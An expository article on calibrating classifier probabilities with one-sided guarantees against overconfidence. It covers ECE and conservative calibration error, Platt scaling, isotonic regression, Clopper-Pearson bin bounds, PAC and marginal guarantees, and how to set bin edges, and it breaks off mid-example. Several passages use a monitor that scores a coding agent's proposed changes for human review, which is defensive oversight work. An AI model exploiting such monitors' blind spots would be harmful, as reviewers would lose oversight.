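# Calibrating predicted probabilities with guarantees against overconfidence

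## Calibration and why the direction of error matters

A probabilistic classifier takes in a case and outputs the probability of some event, such as that an email is spam or that the road ahead is clear. The classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the event occurs, so that among all the cases with a predicted probability of 0.8, the event occurs in about 80%. Many classifiers are poorly calibrated, and statisticians have various methods for correcting them. The ordinary methods are designed to bring predictions as close as possible to the true probabilities, without favoring overestimates or underestimates. A smaller family of methods produces probabilities that, under stated assumptions, rarely exceed the true ones. These methods suit decisions in which too much confidence does far more harm than too little.

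Checking calibration requires many forecasts. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been good. It should rain on about 80% of all the days that get that forecast. Calibrated forecasts can also be uninformative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

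Calibration is useful to anyone who acts on predicted probabilities, as Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*. If someone takes perfectly calibrated predictions at face value and always picks the action with the lowest expected loss, their average loss equals the loss the predictions implied. No other rule for choosing actions from the same predictions would do better on average. This is true whatever the losses are, but only if calibration is perfect, which no real predictor achieves.

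A perfect correction would need the true calibration map, the function c(s) that gives the actual frequency of the event among cases with score s. For a calibrated classifier, c(s) = s. For any other classifier the map is unknown, and people estimate it from a calibration set of labelled cases that were not used to train the model. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of nearly 2,000 experiments, describes the usual method, post-hoc calibration. Practitioners freeze the classifier, use the calibration set to learn a function that turns its scores into better probabilities, and then report that function's output. The method needs only the scores, so it works on any black-box classifier.

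### Reading a reliability diagram

The reliability diagram is the standard way to show calibration. It groups predictions into bins (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on) and plots one point per bin, with the average prediction on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency of the event on the vertical axis. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration. A point above the diagonal means the event happened more often than predicted, and a point below it means less often.

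*Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, includes a reliability diagram of 123 rain forecasts that Hallenbeck published in 1920. Fifteen of the forecasts fell between 40 and 49%, and rain followed eight of them, or 53%, which puts that point above the diagonal. Another 31 fell between 20 and 29%, and rain followed seven of them, or 23%, slightly below the middle of the bin. These points are imprecise because the bins contain few forecasts. In the bin of 15, one rainy day more or less would move the point by almost seven percentage points. The choice of bins also affects the diagram. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) plots one set of rainfall forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins as part of its criticism that researchers choose bins ad hoc.

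From here on, the event is always the good outcome, such as the road being clear, the answer being correct or the system staying safe. A point below the diagonal is then dangerous, because the good outcome happens less often than predicted. A prediction is overconfident if it is above the true probability, and conservative if it is at or below it. Much of the literature uses "overconfident" more loosely, for a classifier whose predictions are too extreme at both ends, such as 0.95 where the truth is 0.85 and 0.05 where the truth is 0.15. Here, only the 0.95 is overconfident, and the 0.05 is conservative.

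### Putting a number on the error

The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one figure. For each bin, take the gap between average prediction and observed frequency, drop the sign, and then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin. Silva Filho and colleagues work both out by hand on a toy set of 30 predictions:

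| Bin | Cases | Average prediction | Observed frequency | Prediction minus frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.2 | 11 | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.08 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.43 | −0.08 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 3 | 0.57 | 0.33 | +0.24 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 7 | 0.77 | 0.29 | +0.48 |
| above 0.8 | 2 | 0.95 | 1.00 | −0.05 |

The ECE comes to about 0.19 and the maximum calibration error to 0.48. Both measures throw away the signs in the last column. Swap the two middle figures in the fourth row, so that the classifier predicts 0.29 where the event happens 77% of the time, and neither result changes, although the classifier has gone from wildly overconfident in that range to wildly cautious. (A one-sided measure exists, the conservative calibration error of Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*.)

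ECE also gives a perfect score of zero to the umbrella forecaster who always announces the average. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) compared 21 classifiers on tabular data, and the one ranked best on a measure closely related to ECE ignores its input and predicts the overall frequency every time. Gopalan and colleagues also cite a proof that no finite sample is enough to estimate ECE in general. Roughly, a classifier can give every case its own score, and a single case can't show how often the event occurs at that score. Binning avoids this problem by grouping neighbouring scores, but it then measures the error of the groups instead of the individual scores.

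### The ordinary corrections

Platt scaling passes the scores through an S-shaped curve. Platt (1999), in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, devised it for a type of classifier whose raw output is a distance from a decision boundary, not a probability. The curve is 1 / (1 + exp(−(ws + b))), and fitting finds the w and b that make the labels in the calibration set most likely. Fitting two parameters takes little data, but the curve cannot match the true relationship between scores and probabilities if that has some other shape. Silva Filho and colleagues show that the method fails on predictions that are too extreme, because an S-curve fitted to raw probabilities pushes them further from the middle. The remedy is to convert each probability p to its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), before fitting, as *Is This Predictor More Informative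 than Another?* (2025) does. A slope w below 1 then pulls the predictions back toward the middle.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never goes with a lower true probability. Among all step functions that never decrease, it picks the one with the smallest squared error on the calibration set, using the Pool Adjacent Violators algorithm, which Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil (2007) discuss. The algorithm sorts the cases by score and writes each label as 1 or 0. Wherever a lower value follows a higher one, it merges the two and gives both their average, repeating this until no value decreases. The labels 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 become 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 1, 1. The result is a set of bins whose edges come from the data. In this example, two successes in a row at the top are enough for the method to report a probability of exactly 1. Silva Filho and colleagues mention that practitioners commonly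 clip such values to slightly less than 1.

In histogram binning, the analyst fixes the bins in advance and assigns each new case the share of successes among the calibration cases in its bin. If 47 of the 50 calibration cases in the top bin turned out safe, every new case in that bin gets a probability of 0.94. Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2014), in *Binary Classifier Calibration*, proved theorems showing that this procedure can make a classifier well calibrated without losing its ability to tell good cases from bad. In practice, some of that ability is lost, because ten bins allow only ten different outputs and cases that the model ranked differently can get the same probability.

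These corrections have a mixed record. Berta and colleagues rank them by the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), which penalises a correction that gives good and bad cases similar probabilities. Smooth curves did better than binning. Platt scaling on log-odds was among the top three methods on two-class problems, but on the largest two-class benchmark, with 832 experiments, no method consistently improved on the uncorrected model. Manokhin and Grønhaug use log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. They found that Platt scaling helped in 49.8% of cases and that isotonic regression made the score slightly worse on average. They warn that some of the damage may come from the smaller training set, since the model can't learn from cases held out for calibration.

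### Above the truth half the time

All three methods treat an overestimate as no worse than an underestimate of the same size, so they should land above the true probability about as often as below it. Allikivi, Järve and Kull (2024) tested this in *Cautious Calibration in Binary Classification*. Because the true calibration map is unknown for real data, they created 100 maps with true probabilities between 0.9 and 1, drew 500 calibration sets from each, and fitted the methods to all 50,000 sets. After label smoothing, an adjustment meant to reduce overconfidence, isotonic regression was above the true probability at a randomly chosen score 55% of the time, and Platt scaling 50%. Capping every fitted map at about 0.998 lowered both figures only to 49%.

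Allikivi and colleagues did not test histogram binning, but a simple example gives no reason to expect it to do better. Suppose that a bin holds 50 calibration cases and that the true success rate is 0.99. The chance that all 50 succeed is 0.99 to the power 50, or about 0.6, and in that case the method reports a probability of 1, which is too high. Otherwise it reports 0.98 or less. The average over many calibration sets is exactly right, but anyone who uses the method has only one.

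### What one percentage point costs

Would it matter if half the errors were on the wrong side, so long as they were small? Allikivi and colleagues answer with an example about choosing a level of risk. A model estimates the probability that the road is clear, and the car's speed depends on the estimate. Call the speed, or any other level of risk, ξ. If the road is clear the gain is ξ. If it is not, the loss is ξ to the power l, where l is a number above 1 that fixes how much faster losses grow than gains. With a true probability c the expected outcome is

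cξ − (1 − c)ξ^l

and setting its derivative to zero gives the best level of risk:

ξ = (c / (l(1 − c)))^(1/(l − 1)).

For l = 2 this is simply c / (2(1 − c)). Now let the true probability be 0.98 and let the driver act on various estimates of it:

| Estimate acted on | Risk level chosen | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| 0.97 | 16.2 | 10.6 |
| 0.98 (the truth) | 24.5 | 12.0 |
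| 0.99 | 49.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.999 | 499.5 | about −4,500 |

An estimate one point too low reduces the gain by 1.4 from a possible 12.0, while an estimate one point too high produces a small loss. Even an estimate eight points too low does better than one that is a point too high.

The asymmetry comes from the 1 − c in the denominator. With l = 2, the expected outcome falls equally on both sides of the best risk level, so taking too much risk is no worse than taking too little by the same amount. But lowering the estimate from 0.98 to 0.97 cuts the chosen risk by a third, while raising it to 0.99 doubles the risk, and at twice the best risk level the expected gain is zero. The loss from underconfidence is also limited, since a driver who acts on an estimate of 0 takes no risk, earns nothing, and forgoes 12.0. The loss from overconfidence has no such limit, because the formula prescribes unlimited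 risk as the estimate approaches 1. Isotonic regression gives an estimate of exactly 1 after an unbroken run of successes among the top scores.

Allikivi and colleagues chose this toy outcome function for its simplicity and concede that a realistic one for driving would be hard to define. Whether overconfidence leads to a loss also depends on l. With l = 3 and the same three probabilities, the best choice gives an outcome of 2.64, acting on 0.97 gives 2.51, and acting on 0.99 gives 1.84. Overestimating by one percentage point therefore doesn't always turn a gain into a loss, but here it still reduces the outcome by about six times as much as underestimating by one point. In the simulations, deliberately low estimates also reduced the mean outcome, because taking the bigger risk sometimes gives a better result.

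### Confidence monitors

The same asymmetry appears whenever a running system acts on an estimated probability that it is safe. A confidence monitor is a program that estimates, while a system runs, the probability that a safety property or an assumption holds. Ruchkin and colleagues built such monitors for machines with neural-network controllers, including an underwater vehicle. Engineers can prove before launch that such a vehicle is safe, but the proof rests on assumptions about its dynamics, sensors and surroundings, and once the vehicle is in the water, nobody may be able to observe directly whether they still hold. The monitor uses the observations so far to estimate the probability that they do. If the estimate drops, the vehicle can switch to a backup controller or call for human help.

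For example, a company might use a coding agent to propose changes to its programs and a monitor to estimate the probability that each change is harmless. A human reviews every change that the monitor scores below 0.97. If the monitor reports 0.95 for a change whose true probability is 0.99, the reviewer wastes a few minutes. If it reports 0.99 when the true probability is 0.95, the change is accepted without review. A monitor corrected by Platt scaling or isotonic regression will make both kinds of mistake, and the company can't tell from its output which kind it has made.

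## Choosing which guarantee to ask for

The company with the coding agent wants a monitor that never overstates the chance that a change is harmless. No useful monitor built from a finite calibration set can guarantee this, because an unlucky draw could fill the set with harmless changes and make any monitor look good. A supplier can offer a lower bound that is rarely too high, but that leaves two things unclear. "Rarely" may refer to calibration sets, to changes or to both, and a bound can be correct for a group of changes as a whole but too high for most changes in it.

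### A bin, a score or a single case

Suppose that 1,000 changes land in the monitor's top bin, and that the counts below match the true frequencies. The monitor reports 0.92 for 600 changes, of which 540 are harmless, and 0.98 for the other 400, of which 396 are harmless. Across the bin, 93.6% of changes are harmless, so a lower bound of 0.93 is correct. But only 90% of the changes that scored 0.92 are harmless, so for them the same bound is three points too high. Suppose also that the changes that scored 0.98 consist of 360 small edits, all harmless, and 40 database migrations, of which 36 are harmless. Then 0.98 is a correct lower bound for that score as a whole but eight points too high for migrations.

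The bound can therefore refer to any of these probabilities:

bin: Pr(safe | score in B)

score: c(s) = Pr(safe | score = s)

single case: Pr(safe | input = x)

The frequency in a bin is an average over the scores in that bin, and the frequency at a score is an average over the cases with that score. A bound that is correct for the average can therefore be too high for some of the individual scores or cases.

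*PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020) bounds the frequency in a bin, which approaches c(s) as the bins get narrower. Allikivi and colleagues object that when the true frequency rises with the score, a single bound for the whole bin tends to hold at the upper end and often fails at the lower end. Their method bounds c(s), but it requires that a higher score never goes with a lower true frequency. For a single case, intervals that are valid for every data distribution cannot in general shrink to zero width, however large the calibration set. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas, in *Distribution-free binary classification*, credit this result to Barber, who built on earlier work by Vovk and colleagues.

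A guarantee for the whole bin is sometimes enough. If the company accepts everything in the top bin without review, and every harmful change causes about the same loss, its losses depend only on the bin's frequency, which here is 64 harmful changes per 1,000. But the driver who picks a different speed for each estimate needs a bound that is correct at each score.

### One calibration set or the average over many

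Let L(s) be the lower bound that a method reports at score s. It depends on the calibration set D, which is random, and the score S of the next case is random as well. A guarantee at level 1 − δ can take any of these forms:

PAC, all scores at once: Pr over D [L(s) ≤ c(s) for every s] ≥ 1 − δ

PAC, one score: Pr over D [L(s) ≤ c(s)] ≥ 1 − δ, for any s picked in advance

marginal: Pr over D and S [L(S) ≤ c(S)] ≥ 1 − δ

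Each form implies the one below it, but not the reverse. With 20 bins and a separate 99% guarantee for each, the chance that at least one bound is too high can reach 20% (about 18% if the errors are independent). Park and colleagues guarantee the bound for all inputs at once. Inputs in the same bin share a bound, so only one bound per bin has to hold.

A marginal guarantee can fail on the cases where people rely on it. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, give the example of a predictor with two outputs. It predicts 0.2 for 90% of cases, where the event happens 30% of the time, and 0.8 for the other 10%, where it happens 60% of the time. For a randomly chosen case, the prediction is within 0.1 of the true frequency with probability 0.9, but a tolerance that covers both outputs must be 0.2. In one-sided terms,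 the predictor is conservative for the 90% of cases scored 0.2 but overconfident by 20 percentage points for the 10% scored 0.8, which are the cases someone would act on.

Averaging over calibration sets causes a different problem, which is easiest to see with an alarm threshold. Here the score measures danger, so a filter refuses any action that scores above the threshold, and a miss is an unsafe action that scores below it. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) gives the standard method. Engineers collect n unsafe examples, choose a miss rate δ, and set the threshold at the k-th lowest score, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down. If the examples and the next unsafe action are exchangeable, the chance of a miss is at most δ. With 99 examples and δ = 0.05, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score.

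That 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 examples that the engineers might have collected, and they have only one. If the examples are independent and no scores are tied, the miss rate varies across these calibration sets according to a Beta(5, 95) distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states this result in terms of coverage, which is one minus the miss rate. The miss rate is above 5% for 44% of calibration sets and above 10% for 2.5% of them.

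To be 99% confident of a miss rate no higher than 5%, the engineers would have to lower the threshold to the lowest of the 99 scores. The chance that the miss rate exceeds 5% is then 0.95 to the power 99, or about 0.6%. The average miss rate drops to 1%, and the filter refuses more safe actions.

General-purpose inequalities cost more data than this exact calculation. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, uses one which, for a recipe with target miss rate α, gives

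Pr over D [miss rate ≤ α + γ] ≥ 1 − exp(−2nγ²).

With α and γ both 0.05, it takes more than 700 examples to be 97.5% confident that the miss rate is at most 10%. The Beta distribution gives practically the same confidence with 99 examples.

### Measuring overconfidence

Once a monitor exists, its users will want to measure how conservative it is, and ECE can't tell them because it drops the sign of each error. Ruchkin and colleagues define the conservative calibration error as

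CCE = max over p of [p − Pr(safe | monitor reports p)].

On data, they sort the reports into ten bins and take the largest value of average prediction minus observed frequency. If the true CCE is zero or less, the monitor is conservative at every value it reports. Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, replace the maximum with a sum over the overconfident bins only, the expected conservative calibration error (ECCE). If bin k holds n_k of the N cases,

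ECCE = Σ (n_k / N) × max(prediction_k − frequency_k, 0).

The Overconfidence Error, an older related measure from *On Mixup Training* (2019), also multiplies each term by the predicted probability, so overconfidence counts more when that probability is higher.

Consider two monitors that sort 1,000 changes into the same three bins:

| Cases | Observed frequency | Monitor A predicts | Monitor B predicts |
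|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 250 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 500 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

Both monitors have gaps of the same sizes, so both have an ECE of 0.04. A's CCE is −0.02 and B's is +0.06. If the company reviews every change scored below 0.97, it reviews all of them under A, but under B it accepts the 500 changes in the bottom row, 25 of which are harmful.

A lower ECE would not protect against overconfidence in a small group of cases. A monitor could be exactly right for 980 changes and report 0.99 for the other 20, about half of which are harmless. Its ECE would be only 0.01, but its CCE would be 0.5. Its ECCE would also be 0.01, because a sum weighted by the number of cases gives little weight to a small group, however large its error.

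The maximum has the opposite weakness, because one sparse bin can determine it. If a bin holds two cases with predictions of 0.95 and one of them fails, the gap is 0.45, but two cases are almost no evidence about the monitor. Cleaveland and colleagues plot only bins with at least 50 samples.

Binning can also hide overconfidence, because overconfident and underconfident cases in the same bin can cancel out (*Two Sides of Miscalibration*, 2023). In the top bin of the earlier example, the average prediction is 0.944 and the frequency is 0.936, a gap of less than one point, although the monitor is two points overconfident whenever it reports 0.92. But bins are necessary when almost every case has its own score. In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025), Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues propose a measure that assesses calibration over intervals of predicted probabilities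 and can be tested with data.

In simulations the true probabilities are known, and a more direct measure is available. The violation rate is the share of claimed lower bounds that are too high:

violation rate = (number of cases with L_i > c_i) / N.

Allikivi and colleagues tested 99% confidence bounds at one random score in each of 50,000 simulated calibration sets. The simplest form of their method had a violation rate of 0.19%. When they gave each bin from isotonic regression a single bound, the rate was 2.0%, twice the permitted 1%.

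The 99% guarantee applies to one score per calibration set. Users care more about all the scores in the one map they have, and the method doesn't guarantee that those are all correct together. With extra conservative adjustments, more than 99% of the maps had no violations, but in the worst maps up to 17% of the bounds were too high. The violation rate also doesn't measure the size of the errors. The binned bounds were wrong far less often than Platt scaling, but they could still lead to large expected losses in the speed-choice example. Allikivi and colleagues suspect that the few errors were large.

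### The monitor that always answers 0

A monitor that reports 0 for every case can never be overconfident, so its violation rate is zero. If CCE were the only criterion, it would rank above any serious competitor. But it is useless, because the company would review every change, as it would without a monitor. Any claim that a monitor is conservative therefore needs a second number that shows how informative the monitor is.

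One such figure is the Brier score. Another is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen safe case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unsafe one, with ties counting as half. On the 1,000 changes in the table above, 750 of them harmless, the results are:

| Monitor | ECE | CCE | ECCE | Brier score (lower is better) | AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
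| A | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0 | 0.138 | 0.82 |
| B | 0.04 | +0.06 | 0.04 | 0.138 | 0.82 |
| Always 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.50 |
| Always 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.50 |

The last two columns show that the constant monitors are uninformative but don't distinguish A from B, so they can supplement CCE but not replace it. AUC is further limited because it depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all of A's predictions by ten would leave its AUC at 0.82, even though no prediction would then exceed 0.091.

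The most informative measure of a lower bound is its width, the distance from the bound up to the observed frequency. (For a two-sided interval, width is the distance between the ends.) Park and colleagues point out that the interval from 0 to 1 always contains the true value, so a method must also keep its intervals short. In an example from Allikivi and colleagues, 999 successes in 1,000 cases support a lower bound of about 0.993 at 99% confidence. A bound of 0.9 from the same data would be just as valid, but it would discard most of the information in the data.

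### What the 99% refers to

Suppose that the top bin of the calibration set holds 459 changes, all harmless. The exact lower bound on the true frequency of harmless changes is then 0.99 at 99% confidence. Under Neyman's definition, which *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* uses, the 99% is how often the procedure gives a correct interval over repeated samples. It is not the probability that the true frequency in this bin is at least 0.99. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains that such a probability requires a prior distribution, which adds assumptions about how plausible each value was before the data came in. According to the review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, even people with long research experience often get this distinction wrong.

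The difference can be large. Suppose 1% of coding agents are excellent and make harmless changes 99.9% of the time, while the rest do so 98.5% of the time. An excellent agent has a 63% chance of making 459 harmless changes in a row, and an ordinary one has about a 0.1% chance. For either kind, the bound is too high in fewer than 1% of calibration sets, as the guarantee requires. But ordinary agents outnumber excellent ones 99 to 1, so 13% of the agents with a perfect record are ordinary, and the bound of 0.99 is too high for all of them. If the company deploys only agents with perfect records, its risk of relying on a false bound is therefore 13% rather than 1%.

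The 0.99 is a bound on the frequency of harmless changes in a bin. Neither number is the probability that the change on the reviewer's screen is harmless, and that probability may be much lower if the change is a database migration.

### Matching the guarantee to the decision

A PAC guarantee is stronger than a marginal one, but it leads to more cautious thresholds and usually requires more data. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) suggests using a PAC guarantee when a single safety violation would have serious consequences and there are enough calibration examples. The choice also depends on whether the user treats all cases alike or adjusts decisions to each score.

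| Guarantee | Decision it supports | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PAC, all bins at once | Treating every case in a bin alike, such as accepting the top bin without review | Some scores or kinds of case in the bin may be much less safe than the average |
| PAC, one score | Deciding whether to act at one score picked in advance | Bounds at other scores may be too high |
| PAC, all scores at once | Adjusting speed, or another level of risk, to each reported probability | Cases with the same score may differ in safety |
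| PAC, miss rate of an alarm | Calibrating once and then running for a long time, where a miss is costly | The misses may all be of one kind |
| Marginal | Routine decisions across many separately calibrated systems, where only the total number of errors matters | The calibration set in use may be an unlucky one, and errors may cluster at high scores |
| Single case | Deciding about one patient or one database migration | The extra assumptions that make the bound informative may be false |

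## Sorting scores into bins and bounding each bin

A company that accepts its monitor's whole top bin without review needs a lower bound on the share of harmless changes in it. Park and colleagues obtain such bounds by replacing the single figure that histogram binning reports for each bin with a confidence interval for the true frequency:

1. Before looking at the calibration labels, choose K bins and an acceptable error probability δ.
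2. Run the model on the calibration set, sort the cases into bins by score, and count the cases n and the successes s in each bin.
3. From n and s, compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for each bin, allowing each interval an error probability of δ/K.
4. When a new case arrives, find its bin and look up the interval. A cautious user takes the lower end as the probability of success.

The bounds are correct whatever the quality of the model, though a poor model gets low ones. The method assumes that calibration cases and new cases are independent draws from the same source, so the bounds may not hold for adversarial inputs or under changed conditions.

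### From a count to a lower bound

Suppose that a bin's true success frequency is c. Each calibration case in the bin is then like the toss of a coin that lands on "safe" with probability c, and the number of successes S follows a binomial distribution. For any candidate value θ of the true frequency, the chance of at least s successes in n cases is

Pr_θ(S ≥ s) = Σ (n choose j) θ^j (1 − θ)^(n − j), summed over j from s to n.

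The Clopper–Pearson bound comes from testing every candidate θ in this way. If a bin with true frequency θ would produce s or more successes with a probability below α, then θ is too low to explain such a good record, and the test rejects it. The probability rises with θ, so the test rejects everything from 0 up to some cut-off. That cut-off is the lower bound L:

Pr_L(S ≥ s) = α.

L can exceed the true frequency c only if the test rejects c, which requires a count so high that a bin with frequency c would reach it with probability below α. These counts run from some s* up to n, and their total probability, Pr_c(S ≥ s*), is therefore also below α. So L is too high in less than a fraction α of calibration sets, whatever c is.

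Nobody has to try the candidates one by one. Imagine drawing n random numbers between 0 and 1 and counting those that are at most θ. The count reaches s exactly when the s-th smallest number is at most θ, and the s-th smallest of n such numbers has a Beta(s, n − s + 1) distribution. Therefore

L = the α quantile of Beta(s, n − s + 1),

which any statistics package can compute. If all n cases are successes, Pr_θ(S ≥ n) is simply θ^n, and the bound is α^(1/n). If none are, the bound is 0.

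Histogram binning assigns a probability of 0.94 to a bin with 47 successes in 50 cases. With α = 0.005, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound for the same bin is 0.80. The bound is this much lower because 50 cases are too few to rule out a true frequency of 0.80 at this level of confidence.

### All the bins at once

Each bin's interval is wrong with probability at most δ/K. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, a rule that statisticians call the union bound. With K bins,

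Pr(at least one interval is wrong) ≤ K × δ/K = δ.

The rule holds even if the errors in different bins are related. The number of cases that land in each bin is random, but this doesn't matter, because the Clopper–Pearson guarantee holds for every n. An empty bin gets the interval from 0 to 1, which can't be wrong. (The printed proof in Park and colleagues joins the K errors with "and" where the argument needs "or", a slip that leaves the theorem intact.)

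For example, with K = 10 and δ = 0.05, each bin is allowed an error probability of 0.005. Suppose the top bin holds 500 cases, all of them successes. Park and colleagues use two-sided intervals, which assign half of the 0.005 to each end, so the lower end is 0.0025^(1/500), or 0.988. Someone who needs only the lower end can assign the whole 0.005 to it and get 0.989.

Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose tool for bounding averages, gives only about 0.92 for the same data. It subtracts the same amount, √(ln(2/α) / (2n)), from the observed share of successes whether that share is 50% or 100%. Success counts vary much less when nearly every case succeeds, and the binomial calculation takes this into account. The two bounds therefore differ most near 1, where a safety monitor needs precision. With 250 successes in 500 cases, they almost agree, at 0.44 for Clopper–Pearson and 0.42 for Hoeffding.

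### How many cases it takes

The formula for a perfect record also shows how much data a claim requires. To show that the true frequency is at least 1 − ε, the bound δ^(1/n) must be at least 1 − ε, which means

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

The table gives the number of cases, without a single failure, for one bin and for each of ten bins that share the same δ:

| Frequency to show | δ | One bin | Each of ten bins |
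|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.05 | 299 | 528 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 459 | 688 |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 2,995 | 5,296 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 6,905 | 9,206 |

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% (δ from 0.05 to 0.001) little more than doubles the number of cases needed, n, because the number depends on the logarithm of δ. Cutting the failure rate ε by a factor of ten takes ten times as many cases. At 95% confidence, n is roughly 3/ε, so a claim of one failure in a million needs about three million cases.

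These figures also assume that there are no failures. One failure raises the required number of cases from 299 to 473, and two raise it to 628. A system that only just meets the target will rarely pass. If its true frequency is 99.5%, it has a 22% chance of 299 successes in a row. To pass 95% of the time, a system would have to fail less than once in 5,800 cases. The engineers also can't keep adding cases until the bound looks good enough, because the calculation assumes that they fixed the number of cases in advance.

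Rare failures are therefore hard to exclude. If one change in 10,000 in the top bin is harmful, 500 calibration cases from that bin will include no harmful changes 95% of the time. The resulting bound of 0.989 is correct, but it is compatible with 1,054 harmful changes among the next 100,000 that the company accepts. A company that can't tolerate more than ten harmful changes in 100,000 would need about 53,000 calibration cases in that bin with no harmful changes among them.

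### Where to put the edges

Equal-width bins are convenient, but a good monitor may score nearly every change above 0.9 and leave the other bins almost empty. Gupta and colleagues prove a calibration guarantee for any fixed set of bins, but note that the guarantee can be unsatisfactory when poorly chosen bins leave one with few cases. The usual remedy is to set the bin edges so that each bin gets the same number of calibration cases. The edges then depend on the calibration data, which seems to break the rule that the bins must be fixed before looking at those data.

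For years, theorists avoided this problem by splitting the calibration set, using one part to choose the bin edges and the other to estimate the frequencies. Gupta and Ramdas show that the split is unnecessary. Their method sorts the calibration cases by score and uses some of the scores, such as the median, as edges. Given that edge, the cases below it behave like independent fresh draws from all cases with scores below the edge, and the same is true above it. The case on the edge is the only exception, so the method leaves it out of the count. With B bins, this excludes B − 1 cases.

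They then apply Hoeffding's inequality to each bin and the union bound to all of them. With probability at least 1 − α over the calibration set, the prediction in every bin is within ε of the true frequency, where

ε = √( ln(2B/α) / (2(⌊n/B⌋ − 1)) )

and ⌊n/B⌋ is the number of cases per bin, rounded down. This guarantee is two-sided, so a prediction may still be too high by as much as ε. Subtracting ε from every prediction makes them all conservative at once, with the same probability. With 5,000 cases, ten bins and α = 0.05, ε is 0.077, and a bin without failures gets a bound of 0.92.

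This is the Hoeffding penalty again, and the engineers can avoid it here too. They can keep the equal-sized bins, replace Hoeffding's inequality with the exact Clopper–Pearson bound, and report 0.99. The exact bound requires only that the labels in each bin be independent draws with the same success probability, which the proof shows they are.

Not splitting the data greatly reduces the number of cases needed. Gupta and Ramdas calculate that the older analysis needs about 17,500 cases to guarantee that, for a new case, a ten-bin prediction is within 0.1 of the true frequency with 90% probability. Their analysis needs 1,500, or 2,900 if all ten bins have to be that accurate at once. On a dataset of credit-card defaults, 500 cases were enough in practice to reach the weaker target, about a third of what the new guarantee requires.

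Placing the bin edges using the scores keeps the bounds valid, but using the labels can invalidate them. Suppose the true frequency is 0.95 at every score and the calibration set has 1,000 cases. An analyst sorts the cases by score and draws a bin around the longest run of successes. A run of 59 gives a 95% lower bound above 0.95, and over 90% of such calibration sets contain one, so the analyst's bound is wrong that often instead of 5% of the time. Isotonic regression also uses the labels to form its bins, which is one reason to distrust a Clopper–Pearson bound on an isotonic bin.

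An analyst who wants to use the labels to choose the bins can do so on one part of the data and compute the bounds on another. The analyst can also fix several sets of bins in advance, divide δ among all the bins, and then use whichever set gives the most useful bounds. Sets of 5, 10 and 20 bins make 35 bins in total, and a bin with 500 successes in 500 cases then gets a bound of 0.987 instead of 0.989.

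Too many bins don't make the bounds wrong, but they do make them useless. If 5,000 calibration cases are all successes and spread evenly over the bins, the one-sided bounds for δ = 0.05 are:

| Bins | Cases per bin | Lower bound in every bin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 500 | 0.989 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.933 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.859 |
| 500 | 10 | 0.398 |

Almost all of the loss comes from having fewer cases per bin. Dividing δ by 100 instead of 10 would lower the bound for 500 cases only from 0.989 to 0.985. But using fewer bins mixes cases with very different scores. Gupta and Ramdas call the choice of the number of bins subjective and suggest about 5 bins for 1,000 cases, 10 for 5,000 and 22 for 20,000. A monitor that has to support claims of 99% needs fewer bins, since their suggestions allow errors of 6 to 12 percentage points.

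Some grouping of scores is unavoidable without further assumptions. Gupta and Ramdas cite a proof that if a method's calibration guarantee holds for every data distribution and its error shrinks to zero as the amount of data grows, its output can't vary continuously with the score.

### Two uses of the bounds

Park and colleagues first tested their intervals on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, using ResNet101, a large image classifier. The good outcome here is a correct top label from the classifier. They used 20,000 images for calibration, 20 bins and δ = 0.01. On 10,000 test images, the observed accuracy fell inside the interval in every bin.

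They then used the same bounds to make the classifier faster. They added an exit a quarter of the way through the network, where a small extra classifier proposes a label. If its confidence is above a threshold, the system accepts the label. Otherwise, the image goes through the rest of the network. A lower threshold saves more time but accepts more wrong labels, so they sought the lowest threshold that keeps the error rate at most two percentage points above the full network's.

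Images on which the early and the final label agree can't change the error. The added error is therefore

Pr(exit, labels differ, early label wrong) − Pr(exit, labels differ, final label wrong).

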